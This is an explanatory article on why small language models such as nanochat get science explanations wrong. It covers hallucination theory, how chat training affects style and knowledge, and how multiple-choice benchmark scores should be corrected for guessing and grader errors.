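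Results from random facts apply only loosely to explanations. Knowing an invented person's employer doesn't help predict their birthplace, whereas the rule that shorter wavelengths scatter more explains both the blue sky and the red sunset. A model that learned the rule would need less space than one that stored the two explanations separately, and training favours such savings because they lower the loss. Morris and colleagues found that once real text exceeded what a model could memorise, the model began to learn general patterns. Nanochat is well past that point. Even if its training text contained only one bit of information per token, the total would be more than five times what the model could memorise.

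A model can also store a text without being able to use it. Allen-Zhu and Li note that when each biography appears in only one wording in the training data, a model can memorise it word for word and still be almost unable to answer questions about the person.

### Why error-free text still leads to errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) gives a proof that even error-free training text wouldn't prevent hallucinations. Generating valid text is at least as hard as telling valid text from invalid, so a model that can't recognise a wrong answer can't reliably avoid writing one.

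They begin with all plausible texts and divide them into a valid set V and a set of errors E. A text with even one falsehood belongs to E. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that it generates something from E. They then set a classification test in which half the examples are valid texts drawn from the training distribution and half are errors picked evenly at random. To use a language model as the classifier, they label a text "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. If err_iiv is the share of examples that this classifier gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then

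err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures poor calibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and those texts' share of the training distribution.

The factor of 2 comes from errors that the classifier mistakes for valid text. Each has a probability of 1/(2|E|) in the test but more than 1/|E| in the model's own output. The classifier can also reject valid texts, if the model gives them a probability of 1/|E| or less. The model's total probability for all texts at or below that threshold must still be within δ of the training distribution's total, and valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of it, so errors must account for the rest.

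Suppose a model has to give people's birthdays. Each question has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is 2/364, or about 0.005. If the classifier gets 10% of the examples wrong and δ is 0.02, the model errs at least 17% of the time.

The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, and Kalai and colleagues expect the errors in real text to push error rates higher. The bound is also only useful when wrong answers greatly outnumber valid ones and δ is small. They argue that pretraining keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. That argument covers models straight after pretraining and may not hold after further training. The proof also doesn't show that hallucination is unavoidable, since a model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes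 no errors, though it predicts ordinary text very badly.

The best-known consequence concerns facts that appear only once. If birthdays follow no pattern and 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once in a sample to estimate how much remained unseen. The full theorem subtracts small corrections:

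err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

sr is the share of training examples whose question appears only once, |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c, and N is the number of training examples. The bound holds with at least 99% probability. If N is 100 million, sr is 20% and δ is zero, the bound is 18%.

An experiment with invented facts supports the idea that recognising an answer is easier than producing it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught 150 made-up facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, to eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Every model learned to judge whether a proposed answer was right before it could give the answer itself. At some points in training, a model judged answers well above chance but almost never produced the right one, and the loss curve did not show this gap. So a chatbot that agrees that blue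 light has a shorter wavelength than red might not have written so unprompted.

### Why rarity doesn't explain the blue sky

Web pages, textbooks and children's encyclopedias repeatedly explain why the sky is blue, so a model must see the explanation more than once. Among facts this common, the share that appear only once is close to zero, so the theorem about single appearances gives no useful bound. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues made this point about capital cities in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the journal version of the paper, and added that models rarely get capitals wrong.

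Frequency doesn't guarantee learning, either. *LMEnt* (2025), a study of how models learn facts from Wikipedia, found that they forgot some facts that appeared more than 1,000 times and learned some that appeared ten times or fewer. Kalai and colleagues discuss invented references, a closer parallel to the blue sky. Models are notorious for producing them, even though authors' web pages, CVs and other papers' reference lists all repeat a publication's details. The researchers suggest that the cause may be a poor model, one that badly represents a pattern the text contains.

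One example of a poor model is a trigram model, an older type of program that predicts each word from only the two before it. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of…" with "her mind", and the same sentence about a man with "his mind". The two preceding words are "out of" in both cases, so the program has no basis for choosing between the endings. It must be wrong at least half the time, even if it is trained on more text.

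The blue-sky mistake has the same form. A trigram model couldn't correctly complete both "Blue light has a wavelength that is…" and "Red light has a wavelength that is…", since the colour comes too early in the sentence. With only one wrong option for each, the general inequality is useless here, because |V|/|E| equals 1. Kalai and colleagues have a separate result for multiple-choice questions:

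err ≥ 2 · (1 − 1/C) · opt(G)

C is the number of options and opt(G) is the lowest misclassification rate that any model of the given type could achieve. For a trigram model with two options, opt(G) is one half, and the minimum error rate is also one half.

Unlike the trigram model, nanochat can use attention to look back to "blue" or "red". A model of its type can represent the distinction, so opt(G) may be close to zero for this question. But Kalai and colleagues also count a model as poor if it doesn't fit a pattern that its type could fit. This could happen if training stops while "shorter" and "longer" are still about equally likely. That is the most plausible explanation for the blue-sky errors, although users' reports aren't detailed enough to confirm it.

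Large models can also be poor in this sense. DeepSeek-V3, which has about 600 billion parameters, counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in each of ten attempts. The related model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one.

One experiment would be to train nanochat on much more text while keeping its size at 561 million parameters. If it then reliably got the wavelengths right, the original training was too brief. If it kept failing, its size or the quality of the text would be a more likely cause. Comparing the $100 and $800 models wouldn't separate the effect of size from the effect of more training text, because the $800 model has more of both.

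### Errors copied from the training text

A model can also get physics wrong because the people who wrote its training text did. If it claims that the sky gets its colour from the oceans, it may be accurately reproducing a mistake in that text, which is a different problem from getting a wavelength wrong.

Lin, Hilton and Evans built *TruthfulQA* (2021) to test for such errors. They chose 817 questions, in 38 categories, that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. Larger models tended to do worse. According to *Think Before You Lie* (2026), GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, was 17% less truthful than GPT-Neo, with 125 million. On the multiple-choice version, most models scored below chance, as one would expect if they tended to pick the popular wrong answer.

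Larger models did worse in three families besides GPT-3, which suggests that the result was not specific to one model. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), a paper on DeepMind's model Gopher, notes that the test's developers had chosen questions that GPT-3 got wrong, which would lower that model's score. The models still did poorly when Lin, Hilton and Evans reworded the questions, so odd phrasing was probably not the cause. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, classed the result as unwanted imitation of the training text.

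The finding is now mainly of historical interest as a claim about size. The models tested had mostly been pretrained and nothing more, and even then, telling GPT-3 to be truthful improved its answers. Kalai and colleagues cite several later studies in which further training reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, so a large modern chatbot is not more likely to repeat a myth just because it is large. For a model like nanochat, which gets little training after pretraining, the finding is still a useful warning that learning to fit web text better can also mean learning more of its mistakes.

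As a model is trained on more correct explanations, it should confuse "shorter" and "longer" less often, but it may keep repeating common misconceptions. A tester could check this by asking the same questions of versions of the model saved at different stages of training and seeing which answers improve.

Adding correct explanations to the training text may not fully remove a misconception. Davidson and colleagues taught models an invented fact and then replaced the answer in the training text with a new one. The models gave the new answer to an open question, but when asked to check the old answer, they still accepted it as well. The new text contained no statement that the old answer was wrong. A model trained on good accounts of scattering might likewise explain the blue sky correctly and then agree with a pupil who suggests that the colour comes from the sea.

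## How chat training adds the manner of an expert

Chat training turns a text predictor into an assistant. This takes about 15 minutes for the smaller nanochat model, according to a third-party model card, *nanochat*. It changes the style of the model's text far more than the information stored in the model.

### The example conversations

Karpathy's original recipe has two stages of chat training, the first called mid-training. Willison's blog entry *nanochat* lists where the examples came from.

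| Source | Contents | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolTalk | General conversations | 460,000 | 10,000 |
| MMLU (auxiliary set) | Multiple-choice questions | 100,000 | none |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| ARC | School science, multiple choice | none | 3,400 |
| Total | | 568,000 | 21,400 |

The multiple-choice questions teach the model to reply with a letter, and the arithmetic problems teach it to set out a sum and use a calculator, so its practice at explaining things in paragraphs has to come mainly from SmolTalk. According to Hugging Face's *smoltalk*, the core of that dataset is 400,000 samples generated with Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. Nanochat uses only part of the full dataset, so the exact share of these samples is unclear, but much of the model's practice consists of copying replies from a model about 720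 times its size.

Each conversation is a single text in which special tokens mark where the user's and the assistant's turns begin and end. Silberstein explains in *chapter 25* that the model needs these markers to tell which words were its own, because its only memory of a chat is the transcript, which it rereads each time it replies. It also has to learn to produce the marker that ends its turn, or it would never stop.

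### Which words count

In the second stage, the training program leaves the user's words out of the loss:

L = −(1/M) · Σ m_t · log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

Here m_t is 1 for tokens the assistant has to write and 0 for all others, and M is the number of tokens where m_t is 1. The model still reads the question, but training no longer penalises it for failing to predict the question.

Silberstein's *Supervised fine-tuning* gives a 48-token example in which the user asks which animal eats only plants, with a cat, a dog, a lion and a rabbit as the options. If every token counted, the correct answer, "D", would carry about a forty-eighth of the weight. With the user's words masked, only the "D" and the end-of-turn marker count.

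A post for researchers, *When doing supervised fine-tuning on chat data*, says that forgetting this mask is by far the most common mistake its author sees in experimental work on AI alignment.

 

In the copy of nanochat's first-stage script that drixo posted as *nanochatt / scripts /mid_train.py*, the program discards the mask, so the model practised writing the user's lines as well as the assistant's. Silberstein considers this reasonable while a model is still building a foundation. Training on the user's lines might help explain why AnonHP's copy started writing like a complaining pupil, though one transcript can't establish the cause. A later version of the recipe, which drixo posted as *nanochat-train / scripts /chat_sft.py*, has a single stage of chat training and masks the user's words throughout.

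The mask helps much less with an explanation than with a multiple-choice answer. In a 150-token reply about why the sky is blue, "shorter" is only one token, so it has little effect on the loss, as in pretraining.

### What so few examples can change

Silberstein followed the recipe for the larger nanochat model, which Karpathy pretrained on 38 billion tokens. The first stage of chat training used about 425 million tokens, or 1.1% of the pretraining total. The second used about 10 million, or 0.03%, and took less than five minutes.

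The second stage barely changed the loss on conversations that Silberstein held back for testing, from 0.833 to 0.839. Accuracy on 1,024 questions from ARC-Easy, the simpler part of the science set, rose from 63% to 67% between the first check and the last. The smaller model also improved on ARC-Easy, from 35.6% to 38.8%, but it gained only 0.4 percentage points on the broader MMLU test and lost 0.7 on the harder ARC questions. Since the second stage includes ARC-Easy training questions, some of the gain on ARC-Easy may come from practice with that kind of question.

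An expert's manner is easier to learn than facts from so little text because almost every example shows it, while a given fact about light might appear in only a few.

### The veterinary doctor

A model that has learned to answer questions, but not who is answering, can reply as if it were a person with a career. When Willison asked one to "Tell me about dogs", the reply opened with "I'm delighted to share my passion for dogs with you". It then described the speaker's work as a vet and the owners the speaker had helped, and mentioned 1,000 dogs. The reply hit its length limit after about 80 words, and almost all it had said about dogs themselves was that their faces light up at treats and toys.

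The model may have invented a career as a vet because people who write warmly about dogs often mention their experience with them, which makes such a claim a likely continuation of a friendly answer. Nothing in the list of training data identified the model as a computer program. But this was one reply from one copy, so it doesn't show how often nanochat invented a profession.

Karpathy soon gave the model an identity. Turing Post's *FOD#125* (2025) dates this to the middle of October, whereas Willison published the dog reply on 13 October, the day of the release. Mintlify's guide to the method, *custom identity*, explains that the developer writes a fact sheet with the model's name, maker, abilities and limits. A larger model uses the sheet to write about 1,000 conversations, with users from beginners to sceptics and openings from "hi" to technical questions. This costs 10 to 25 cents with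 the cheapest model on the guide's price list. The developer mixes these conversations into the chat data, and nanochat's script goes through them twice.

These conversations can teach facts as well as manner because they repeat the same few facts so often. If most of them give the model's name, the name appears well over 1,000 times in training. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored the most after 1,000 exposures to each fact.

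The model learns whatever the conversations contain. According to Turing Post, Karpathy's version sometimes called its maker "King". One published set of conversations gives January 2025 as the date Karpathy created the model, nine months before the release. The fact sheet in Mintlify's guide also includes a warning that the model may make mistakes or hallucinate. A pupil who asks such a model whether it is reliable may get a modest and accurate reply, but the model learned that reply the same way it learned its name. The reply applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't help the pupil tell a correct explanation of the sky from a wrong one.

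### Models that imitated ChatGPT

Training a weak model on a stronger one's replies was already popular in early 2023, when several teams announced cheap models that seemed nearly as good as ChatGPT. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested how much this training improved such models. They trained GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and Meta's LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, most of which users had shared online.

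About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. Tests of factual knowledge gave a very different result. The table below shows scores on one of them, Natural Questions, which requires an exact match with the right answer. ChatGPT scored 31.

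| Model | Before imitation | After general conversations | After short factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Training on general conversations lowered the scores, though this doesn't prove that the models lost facts. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that the conversational style conflicts with what the test requires. The last column shows that narrower imitation could raise scores. For that version, the researchers had ChatGPT write about 6,000 questions and short answers in the style of the test. With so few examples, the models probably got better at retrieving facts they already had rather than learning many new ones.

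Style changed much more. GPT-4, acting as a judge, found an authoritative tone in 57% of the original LLaMA's outputs and in 98% to 99% after imitation training. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the original model also used a list 13% of the time, while the imitator with the most training did so 81% of the time. A second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt used a list only slightly more often, 83% of the time.

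When asked how one machine-learning method improves on another, ChatGPT and the imitator both wrote an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, but the imitator's was completely wrong. Crowd workers without specialist knowledge could easily miss the imitator's mistakes because the two answers looked so alike, and GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the workers'.

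More imitation data did little to close the gap, while a larger base model helped substantially. The models and the ChatGPT of that period are long out of date, so the scores are weak evidence about current small models. The split between style and knowledge is still relevant to nanochat, which learns to converse largely from a stronger model's text. *pretraining priors d26 sft* (2026) is a research model built on a modified version of nanochat. Its description warns that SmolTalk teaches a chat format rather than refusals and that the model "hallucinates freely", but gives no error rate.

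Developers can also train a model's manner deliberately. RLHF Book's *Lecture 13* (2026) describes how they remove stock phrases such as "Certainly" from the training data and generate examples of the behaviour they want. It adds that little public research on such training existed by mid-2026. A commercial model's assured tone may therefore partly reflect choices that its developer hasn't published.

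### Training on facts the model doesn't know

A reply from a model with 405 billion parameters will often contain facts that a model with 561 million never learned. Some researchers suspected that training on such replies teaches a model to guess, because it has to produce statements it has no basis for. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the related worry that learning new facts makes a model worse at recalling old ones.

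The researchers used PaLM 2-S, the middle of five sizes of a Google model, and short questions about people, places and works. They first sorted the questions by whether the model could already answer them. They gave it each question with ten different sets of worked examples, and for each set they collected its most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. If none of the 170 answers was right, they classed the fact as unknown. They then trained copies of the model on equal-sized sets with different shares of unknown facts, and tested them on questions outside the training set.

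The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to give answers it already knew. If training stopped at the best point, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown examples did almost no harm, because the model hadn't yet learned most of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its other answers had become worse. Between those two points, the accuracy of a copy trained only on unknown facts fell from 37.5% to 25.8% on the full test, and from 95.6% to 55.8% on facts that the original model had reliably known.

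A simple formula fitted most of the results (R² = 0.86):

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Accuracy is in per cent, k is the share of the whole training set made up of known examples that the model has learned, and u is the corresponding share for unknown examples. Suppose half the examples are unknown. When the model has learned 90% of the known half and 10% of the unknown half, k is 0.45, u is 0.05 and the predicted accuracy is 39.8%. Once the model has learned all the examples, the predicted accuracy drops to 36.4%.

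Nanochat's chat training goes through most of its conversations only once or twice, so this kind of damage is probably small. But the experiment used accuracy as a stand-in for hallucination. It didn't measure whether a model would guess when it could have admitted it didn't know.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews a 2024 study by Kang and colleagues, who found that a model faced with an unfamiliar question imitates the responses to unfamiliar questions in its training data. The model therefore tends to write a confident explanation if those responses were confident explanations, but may admit ignorance if they did. The paper also reviews a 2025 study by Sun and colleagues, who found that newly learned answers became more probable in unrelated contexts too. For example, a model that has just learned that a certain observatory is in Chile might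 start placing other observatories there.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* also points out that the earlier experiments mixed different types of knowledge in the same training set. Those experiments therefore can't show which types do the most harm, or whether training on a new fact about a person affects how a model explains light at all.

### What better training can add

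Learning from a stronger model can still bring large gains, especially if the student learns from more than the finished text. In distillation in the strict sense, the student tries to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token:

L = −Σ q(w) · log p(w)

Here q(w) is the teacher's probability for token w and p(w) is the student's. After "blue light has a wavelength that is", a teacher might give "shorter" 0.95, "smaller" 0.04 and "longer" 0.001. The student learns from these probabilities that "smaller" also fits and "longer" doesn't, while the text alone would show it only "shorter". As Gudibande and colleagues note, companies usually hide these probabilities, so imitators have to train on the teacher's text. Many developers now call that "distillation" too.

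Another approach is to train a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. *Dissecting Physics Reasoning in Small Language Models* (Scaria, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) tested two versions of Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini, the same size but one with extra training in reasoning, on high-school physics questions, with another language model as the grader. The version with extra training got 77% of the final answers right and gave fully correct reasoning in 30% of its responses, compared with 51% and 11% for the ordinary version.

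These are big improvements at the same model size, and they are evidence against the idea that later training changes only the style. The written reasoning also improved, but it was still correct far less often than the answers. At most about 39% of the reasoning version's right answers had fully correct reasoning behind them, compared with at most 22% for the ordinary version.

The comparison doesn't show what the extra training added, but one likely addition is a procedure for solving problems: write down the known quantities, choose a formula, work one step at a time and check the result. The same procedure applies to thousands of problems, so a model can learn it from a limited number of examples. For instance, nanochat's optional reinforcement learning stage raised its score on arithmetic word problems from 4.6% to 7.6% without giving it any new facts about the world.

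Learning a procedure doesn't correct a model's wrong facts. When working out the height of the noon Sun, a model that has learned to use a calculator will add up the angles correctly, but it still needs to know that the Earth's axis tilts by 23.4 degrees. If it has stored the wrong tilt, it will get the wrong height.

A model can sometimes use reasoning to work out a fact that it fails to recall at first. For example, if it has learned that shorter wavelengths scatter more and that blue light has a shorter wavelength than red, it can infer that blue light scatters more. Davidson and colleagues found that models could recognise a correct answer before they could produce it, so a model that checks its own draft might also catch a mistake such as writing "longer" instead of "shorter". Neither method works if the model never learned the relevant facts, or learned them wrongly.

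A developer could fill a particular gap by generating 1,000 varied conversations about why the sky is blue and training the model on them, the same way Karpathy taught nanochat its name. The model would probably learn to explain the blue sky well, but it might still fail when asked about sunsets or a green sky.

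## What science test scores say about a small model

Nanochat's script ends by producing a table of test scores for the new model, which Karpathy calls a report card. Three of the tests are multiple choice and include science. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge use questions from American school science exams, and MMLU covers 57 subjects, four of them in physics or astronomy. In *nanochat*, the $100 model scores 38.8% on ARC-Easy, 28.1% on ARC-Challenge and 31.5% on MMLU. Blind guessing would earn about 25% on each test, so these scores are weaker than they look.

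### How a program marks a lettered answer

In these tests, a script called *chat_eval.py* shows the model a question with four options labelled A to D. According to *chat eval*, a page of Mintlify's guide to nanochat, the script then compares the values the model gives to those four letters as the next token. The letter with the highest value counts as the model's answer. The script can process many questions at once because the model doesn't have to write any text.

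A test might ask why air scatters blue light more than red, with "Blue light has a shorter wavelength" as option B. The model might assign a probability of 2% to "B", 1% to each of the other letters, and nearly all the rest to words such as "The". It would earn the point because "B" is the most probable of the answer letters. A model that assigned 99% to "B" would earn the same point, and neither result would show that the model could produce the word "shorter" by itself.

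Before chat training, a model has had little practice with lettered options, so nanochat tests its base model differently. In *core eval*'s example, the program tries London, Paris and Berlin as endings to "The capital of France is" and picks the one the model predicts with the lowest loss. Universal Computing Research's *Compact Language Model Index*, a ranking of very small models, also scores the full text of each answer in its common-sense test, so that a model's bias toward a particular letter isn't mistaken for knowledge.

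Newer models usually reason in writing before they choose an answer, and a program then searches the reply for a letter. The testing company Artificial Analysis marks a phone-sized model wrong if it runs out of tokens before it gives a final answer, according to its *Mobile Device Benchmark Set Methodology*. A low score can therefore mean that the model wrote too much before answering.

### The correction for guessing

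Testers can remove the points that guessing would earn with a simple formula:

corrected score = (s − c) / (1 − c)

Here s is the share of questions the model answered correctly and c is the chance level. The formula assumes a model that answers a share k of the questions correctly without guessing and picks at random on the rest. Such a model would score s = k + (1 − k) · c, and solving for k gives the correction. A score at chance becomes 0% and a perfect score stays at 100%.

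For the $100 model on ARC-Easy, this gives (0.388 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 18%. The table shows the same calculation for its other scores and for two related models.

| Model | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's $100 run (*nanochat*) | 38.8% → 18% | 28.1% → 4% | 31.5% → 9% |
| Another user's run of the same recipe (*NanoChat Speedrun Model*) | 33.4% → 11% | 30.5% → 7% | 29.6% → 6% |
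| A 1.38-billion-parameter adaptation (*nanochat-d24*) | 52.6% → 37% | 42.5% → 23% | 35.3% → 14% |

ARC-Challenge has 1,172 test questions, so the 95% confidence interval for Karpathy's 28.1% runs from about 25.5% to 30.6%. After correction for guessing, the range is just under 1% to 7.5%, which means the model may have barely beaten chance. The two runs of the $100 recipe also differ by more than 5 points on ARC-Easy, or nearly 130 questions, so the scores of one model trained with the recipe are only a rough guide to another's.

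The correction works only if a model either can answer a question or guesses at random from all the options, which is rarely true. A model that could always rule out two of the four options and then guessed would score 50%, or 33% after correction, without being able to answer a single question reliably. So nanochat's 18% on ARC-Easy doesn't mean it can reliably answer a particular 18% of school science questions.

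Corrected scores can also fall below zero. The base model from the second $100 run scored −13% on one set of yes-or-no questions, measured on the same scale. Universal Computing Research lists 18 models with 1.4 million to 494 million parameters, and 12 of them have negative scores on ARC-Challenge. One likely reason is that the test includes only questions that two simple programs both got wrong. One program looked up sentences, and the other counted which words occur together. A model that relies on word associations will tend to choose the same wrong options.

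The same ranking includes a grammar test, but here, how well a model writes is a poor guide to how much science it can recognise. The smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, has corrected scores of 67.5 on grammar, 19.3 on ARC-Easy and −3.4 on ARC-Challenge. Liquid AI's LFM2 350M scores lower on grammar, at 58.1, but higher on the two science tests, at 55.2 and 19.5.

### Learning the letters

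Willison's list shows that nanochat's chat training included questions from the same collections as the tests. These came from the collections' training portions, so the model wasn't trained on the test questions themselves. But it was trained on thousands of questions in the same format, which may account for part of any improvement.

The scores in *nanochat-d24* suggest that a large part of a small model's score depends on knowing how to answer multiple-choice questions. After 3.8 days of pretraining, the model got 23.9% on ARC-Easy, 25.0% on ARC-Challenge and 23.6% on MMLU, all at chance. After another seven and a half hours of chat training, including three passes through the MMLU practice questions, its scores rose to the much higher ones in the table. In those few hours, it probably learned to connect a letter with an answer it could already recognise, rather than learning most of its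 school science.

The second $100 run, whose owner also published the base model's scores, supports this reading. Nanochat corrects those scores for guessing, so 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect (see *core metric*). The base model scored 0.53 on ARC-Easy, or about 65% of questions right, when the program compared the text of the answers. After chat training, the same model got only 33.4% right when answering with letters, or 0.11 on the corrected scale. The two tests aren't identical, since the program also shows the base model a few solved examples first. Even so, the gap is large enough that nanochat's report card probably understates how often the $100 model can recognise a correct answer.

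The $800 model seems to have learned to answer multiple-choice questions by letter. Silberstein's copy scored 67% on ARC-Easy, or 56% after correcting for guessing. Some of its lead over the $100 model may therefore come from skill at taking the test, though it was also bigger and trained on more text.

### The best current models under 4 billion parameters

Some small models do far better than Nanochat. In Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)*, K2 Horizon 3.7B, from the Institute of Foundation Models, ranks first on a combined measure of ability. MiniCPM5-2B, a 2.5-billion-parameter model from the open-source group OpenBMB, ranks second. MiniCPM5-2B scored 70.2% on GPQA Diamond, or about 60% after correction, on graduate-level questions much harder than anything in ARC.

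The scores below are for models that reason in writing before they answer, though developers don't always say whether the models they compare theirs with did so.

| Model | Parameters | GPQA Diamond | Corrected | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon-0.9B | 0.9 billion | 27.3% | 3% | *K2 Horizon 0.9B GGUF* |
| MiniCPM5-1B | 1 billion | 26.3% | 2% | *K2 Horizon 0.9B GGUF* |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2.3 billion | 45.6% | 27% | OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5 2B* |
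| LFM2.5-2.6B | 2.6 billion | 55.8% | 41% | OpenBMB |
| Granite 4.2 3B | 3 billion | 55.9% | 41% | OpenBMB |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 2.5 billion | 70.2% | 60% | OpenBMB |

OpenBMB took its GPQA figures from Artificial Analysis, so the top score isn't just a developer's own claim. Small differences between testers' numbers still mean little. Qwen3.5-2B gets 45.6% in these figures but 54.9% in *K2 Horizon 0.9B GGUF*, a 9-point gap. On a test of only 198 questions, a 3-point rise like the one Liquid AI reported for its 350-million-parameter model is six more correct answers.

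A small model can still score well on science tests after being compressed to run on a phone. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence at pocket scale* (2026) reports that Nanbeige4.2-3B got 67% on GPQA Diamond with its parameters stored in 4 bits or fewer. But on an iPhone 17 Pro it writes only 14 tokens a second, or about 850 a minute, and its average over five tests fell from 63 to 18 when the testers limited each answer to a minute. A pupil using it on a phone may not wait long enough to get answers as good as the GPQA score suggests.

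Two of the models with about a billion parameters can do hard mathematics, though models of that size look useless at science in this table. K2-Horizon-0.9B solved 41.7% of the problems in AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, and MiniCPM5-1B solved 40.4%. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, with no options to choose from, so guesses are almost never right. Qwen3.5-0.8B got 1.0% on AIME and only 11.9% on GPQA Diamond, which is so far below the 25% expected from guessing that bad luck is a very unlikely explanation. The model may often have failed to give a usable letter, in which case the correction for guessing doesn't apply to it.

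Models of this size still can't solve research-level physics problems. MiniCPM5-2B scored 0% on CritPt, a set of problems that physicists wrote about the frontiers of their field (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

### Recall without lookup

Answering a pupil's question about the sky takes facts as well as reasoning. To test recall, developers ask models short factual questions without answer options or internet access. Well-known tests of this kind include OpenAI's SimpleQA, released in 2024. A newer one, AA-Omniscience from Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in law, business, health, software, science and the humanities. A model judge marks each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

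MiniCPM5-2B attempted only 29% of the questions and got 8% of the total right, so a little over a quarter of the answers it gave were correct. The same model scored 70% on GPQA Diamond.

The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because AA-Omniscience asks about obscure details that large models also struggle with. Comparing how each score changes with model size is more informative. IFM's *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8* reports 87.3% on GPQA Diamond and 23.0% on AA-Omniscience for a model with about 150 times as many parameters as MiniCPM5-2B. The larger model's corrected GPQA score is about two fifths higher (83% against 60%), while its recall is nearly three times as high. Different developers trained the two models on different data, so size isn't the only possible cause, but we would expect this pattern if limited storage holds back recall more than problem-solving.

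Models with 9 billion parameters fall in between. Qwen3.5 9B got 16% on AA-Omniscience, twice MiniCPM5-2B's score. Another 9-billion-parameter model had the best recall, 15%, among the phone-sized models in Artificial Analysis' August tests.

Very long training hasn't removed the problem. According to *Deploy local agents everywhere with LFM2.5-2.6B* (2026), Liquid AI pretrained LFM2.5-2.6B on about 34 trillion tokens, roughly 13,000 per parameter. It scores −29.5 on the AA-Omniscience index, which, as Artificial Analysis explains, runs from −100 to 100 and is negative when wrong answers outnumber right ones. Its larger competitors score lower, from −49 to −74, partly because they guess more. Among models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, Artificial Analysis (2026) found scores as low as −89, for Qwen3.5 0.8B. If the index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Qwen3.5 0.8B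 got at most about 5.5% of the questions right.

These scores don't measure how likely a small model is to explain correctly why the sky is blue. That explanation appears far more often in training text than the facts in AA-Omniscience do, so a model with 8% recall on obscure questions could easily know it.

### Choosing an answer and producing one

In the discussion attached to OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5-1B*, a user who had tried several small models complained that multiple-choice tests make them look much better than they are. The user's favourite example was "What is the third planet from the sun?" Nearly all models with about a billion parameters answered Mercury, the user wrote, although many of them, including MiniCPM5-1B, could list the planets in the right order. The user argued that a model needs only a hint to pick the correct answer from a list of options, and that leaked test questions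 can provide that hint.

OpenBMB replied that it had removed test questions from its training data and that the model also did well on tests that weren't multiple choice, such as AIME. The user accepted that mathematics and programming had improved, but said that nearly everything else had stayed the same or got worse.

Both sides have a point, but they are talking about different abilities. A high AIME score is good evidence that the model can carry out long calculations, but no evidence that it can name the third planet. The user gave 25% on GPQA Diamond as an example of an inflated score, but random guessing would earn 25%, so correcting for guessing reduces the score to zero. The complaint about inflation is stronger for MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options and the same correction lowers the user's figure of 50% only to about 44%.

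The planet example comes from the private tests of one person, who did not report how many attempts they made, but it matches Davidson and colleagues' finding that recognising a correct answer comes before producing it.

### When the test is wrong

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that the marking of hard physics questions also deserves suspicion. The team, based mainly at Yale, had noticed that leading models got poor marks on physics tests, while physicists who used the models at work found them very capable. The team checked six tests. UGPhysics, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics use questions taken from existing exercises and exams, or similar to them, ranging from high-school to advanced level. Experts wrote new questions for the other three: CritPt, CMT-Benchmark (on the theory of solids and liquids) and HLE-Physics (the physics part of Humanity's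 Last Exam).

For four of the tests, the team had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol answer 502 questions. It had up to five attempts at each question on HLE-Physics and PHYBench, and one on the other two tests. The original marking programs rejected its answers to 250 questions, and physics PhD students then sorted these by cause. They recorded a model error if the question and reference answer were sound but the model's answer was wrong, and a grader error if the program had rejected a correct answer. If the question or reference answer was faulty, they recorded a benchmark error, whatever the model had written.

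| Test | Apparent failures | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

Only 12 of the 250, or about 5%, were the model's fault.

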